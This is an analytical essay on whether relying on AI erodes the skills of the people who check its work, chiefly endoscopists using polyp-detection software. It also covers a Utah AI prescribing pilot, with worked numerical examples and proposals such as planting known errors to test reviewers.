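The surveys by Hümmer and colleagues are weak evidence that AI use damages people's ability to check its work. Some participants left between surveys and new ones joined, there was no comparison group, and the researchers did no statistical tests. Lower confidence also does not necessarily mean lower ability, since people who have seen an AI make mistakes may become less confident because they judge it more accurately. The researchers report accuracy of 95% on the easiest problem and 48% on the hardest, but this does not show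 a decline over time.

For AI that writes code or reports, unaided skill is an even less certain guide to oversight. Overseers review finished work, and people who do this every day are practising. A programmer could become slower at writing code but better at finding faults in it. Mitchell and colleagues expect programmers to get worse at finding faults, partly because experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. But a developer who takes a shortcut to meet a deadline may still be able to review code properly. Whether reviewing maintains skill probably depends on whether reviewers later find out which errors they missed.

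The forecast of weaker oversight could also come true without any deskilling. Margondai and colleagues describe a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best AI model 39%. Within about a year, AI models had overtaken the experts. An expert who would get a question wrong is poorly placed to check the AI's answer to it, however well they have kept up their skills. Practice without AI would not prevent oversight from weakening in this way.

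### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose an AI misses 100 of 1,000 lesions and a doctor catches 75 of those 100. The other 25, or 2.5% of the total, go undetected. If the doctor's skill fell by 21%, the relative drop in the Polish study, they would catch about 59 and miss 41. If the doctor instead kept their full skill but trusted the AI so much that they caught only 30 of the 100, 70 would go undetected.

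| Situation | Lesions the doctor must find without help | Share the doctor finds | Lesions missed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on, full skill | 100 | 75% | 25 (2.5%) |
| AI on, skill reduced by 21% | 100 | 59% | 41 (4.1%) |
| AI on, automation bias | 100 | 30% | 70 (7.0%) |
| AI on, reduced skill and automation bias | 100 | 24% | 76 (7.6%) |
| AI off, full skill | 1,000 | 75% | 250 (25%) |
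| AI off, skill reduced by 21% | 1,000 | 59% | 408 (41%) |

These numbers rest on two assumptions. The first is that the whole fall in the Polish data was a loss of skill, which favors the deskilling hypothesis. The second is that the doctor finds the lesions the AI misses as easily as other lesions. In practice the AI probably misses many of the lesions that people also find hard, so doctor and AI together would miss more than shown in every row with the AI on.

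Lost skill matters most when the AI is unavailable, adding 158 missed lesions compared with 16 when the AI is on. If the doctor already relies heavily on the AI, lost skill adds only six, because the doctor was finding so few of the lesions the AI missed. A hospital worried about a power cut or a cyberattack should therefore give priority to unaided skill, while one worried about the AI's everyday errors should first find out how often its doctors catch them.

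The 30% in the example is an assumption, so the example does not show that automation bias is the bigger problem in reality. Bias causes more missed lesions than the assumed loss of skill only if it lowers the catch rate by more than 16 percentage points. In the trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT, the share of correct diagnoses was about 14 points lower with flawed suggestions than with error-free ones, but part of that gap may reflect help from the error-free suggestions. In the eye-tracking experiment with colonoscopy videos, people missed no more polyps with CADe on than with it off.

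There is still a good case for dealing with automation bias first. Randomised experiments have shown that it happens, it can affect people from their first day with a tool, and an employer can test for it in an afternoon. Deskilling among experts is less certain and takes much longer to measure.

Other changes could outweigh a loss of skill this large. If a better AI missed only 50 of the 1,000 lesions, the deskilled doctor would let about 20 through, fewer than the fully skilled doctor did with the older AI. But if doctors trusted the better AI so much that they caught only 30% of its misses, 35 would get through. With the older AI, a second deskilled doctor who checked the same images independently would reduce the number of missed lesions from 41 to about 17.

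That last figure is optimistic, because two people tend to overlook the same difficult lesions, especially if both have learned to wait for the same software. Still, organisations that supervise AI rarely have to rely on one person. Bengio and colleagues describe "defence-in-depth", in which developers and users combine several imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, and a second reviewer for actions with serious consequences. A forecast based only on individual skill leaves out these safeguards, so it is more relevant where organisations are removing them, for example by having one person read each mammogram instead of two.

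### From three months to a whole career

The Polish study has one detection rate from before the AI arrived and one from after, and many trends fit two points. If the rate kept falling by six points every three months, it would reach zero after about 14 months, which is absurd. If it fell by 21% of its current value every three months, it would be about 11% after a year. If the doctors changed their habits once and then kept the new ones, it would stay at 22.4%. It could also recover as they got used to switching between days with and without AI.

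Other evidence makes the steep declines hard to believe. The three-year Japanese study could have missed an early drop or a small loss, but not a collapse. The AI will also change, so a forecast for 2035 based on software from 2021 assumes that people will respond the same way to a much more capable tool.

Over longer periods, the skills of newcomers matter more than those of veterans. If careers last 30 years and people retire at a steady rate, a profession replaces fewer than 1% of its members in three months, but a third in ten years and half in 15. Suppose veterans permanently lose a tenth of their skill, while newcomers who train with AI reach only 70% of the old standard. After 15 years, the average would be 20% below the old standard, and newcomers would account for three-quarters of the shortfall.

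Never-skilling may also be harder to reverse than deskilling, because someone who never had the skill lacks the foundation that a rusty veteran can build on. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI agents may never gain the knowledge they would need to take over when the agent fails.

However, newcomers won't necessarily be less skilled. The randomised experiments suggest that much depends on whether the AI gives learners finished answers, and the few endoscopists in Kraków who trained with CADe did not do worse without it. A long-term forecast therefore depends on how professions train people, which they can still change. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend formal tests of trainees' competence, teaching on the flat polyps that CADe handles poorly, and studies that follow young endoscopists for years.

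### Precautions and what they cost

Uncertain evidence can justify a precaution if its drawbacks are small. The usual proposals are regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. If CADe raises the ADR by eight points, as in the pooled trials, a hospital that turned it off for one examination in 20 would find adenomas in about four fewer patients per 1,000. That is a small loss, but patients would bear it. Practice on recorded examinations would avoid this loss but would not include handling the camera.

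Whether this practice works is less clear than its supporters suggest. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule as practice. That did not prevent the fall in their detection, if AI was the cause. If AI was not the cause, the study gives no reason to schedule the practice. Sessions in which doctors learn what they missed might work better than ordinary days without AI, but researchers have not tested this in endoscopists.

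Bengio and colleagues point out that people delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so forcing them to work without it goes against their incentives and gives up some of the benefits. Chalkidis and Søgaard propose a redesign that leaves the AI on but has it ask the user questions before giving a long answer. They illustrate the idea with three sample conversations and have not tested whether it preserves anyone's skills.

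Separate records are easier to justify, but they would still measure unaided detection and overall results with AI, not how often doctors catch the AI's errors.

To measure directly whether an overseer catches an AI system's errors, Mitchell and colleagues recommend inserting known mistakes into its output and recording whether the overseer notices them. They cite research on airport security, where software tests screeners by adding images of fake threats to baggage X-rays. With 100 planted errors, an employer could estimate a catch rate of 75% to within about nine percentage points. Bengio and colleagues mention similar "reliance drills", in which organisations periodically test whether staff depend too much on AI. Because nobody should hide a real patient's lesion to test a doctor, these tests would have to use recordings or stored images in medicine.

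Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results to judge performance, and staff might then concentrate on spotting the planted errors instead of the real ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed error as a reason for a break, a change of task or retraining.

Another reply to the forecast is that some skills should be allowed to lapse. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that where AI clearly improves care, health services have to decide which tasks to hand over to it. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They present this as a reason not to assume that AI will do harm, but note that AI can take over reasoning as well as arithmetic.

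The comparison with calculators has limits, because calculators almost never give a wrong answer and a broken one is easy to replace. People can reasonably let a skill go if the tool is that reliable, a backup is available and someone can catch its errors without the old skill. CADe does not yet meet these conditions, because it misses some polyps and the doctor is usually the only one who could notice. A hospital could still decide that doctors no longer need to be good at finding the tiniest growths unaided, if missing them does patients little harm.

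### A prescribing scheme that relies on doctors' judgement

Utah is already running a pilot that depends on these choices. On 5 October 2026, it began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, by Becker's Hospital Review (2026), describes how oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

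Deskilling is a small risk here for now. Acne is one narrow condition, and the reviewing physicians can keep up their skills by treating other patients. The AI can also choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm if a reviewer misses a bad choice. The risk would grow if similar systems took over most routine prescribing, because reviewers would then treat fewer patients themselves. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

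Automation bias is the more immediate concern, since a physician who reviews one sensible prescription after another may begin to approve them without much thought. We could not tell this from the number of errors the physician reports. Suppose the AI chooses the wrong treatment for one patient in 100. A careful physician who catches 75% of its errors would still have a 47% chance of finding none among the first 100 patients. An inattentive one who catches 30% would have a 74% chance, and still a 22% chance after 500 patients.

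A clean record could therefore mean that the AI is safe or that the reviewers have stopped looking. Adding invented cases with deliberately wrong prescriptions to the weekly sample would help distinguish between the two. Repeating the test each year, with new cases of the same difficulty, would show whether the reviewers were getting worse at catching errors.
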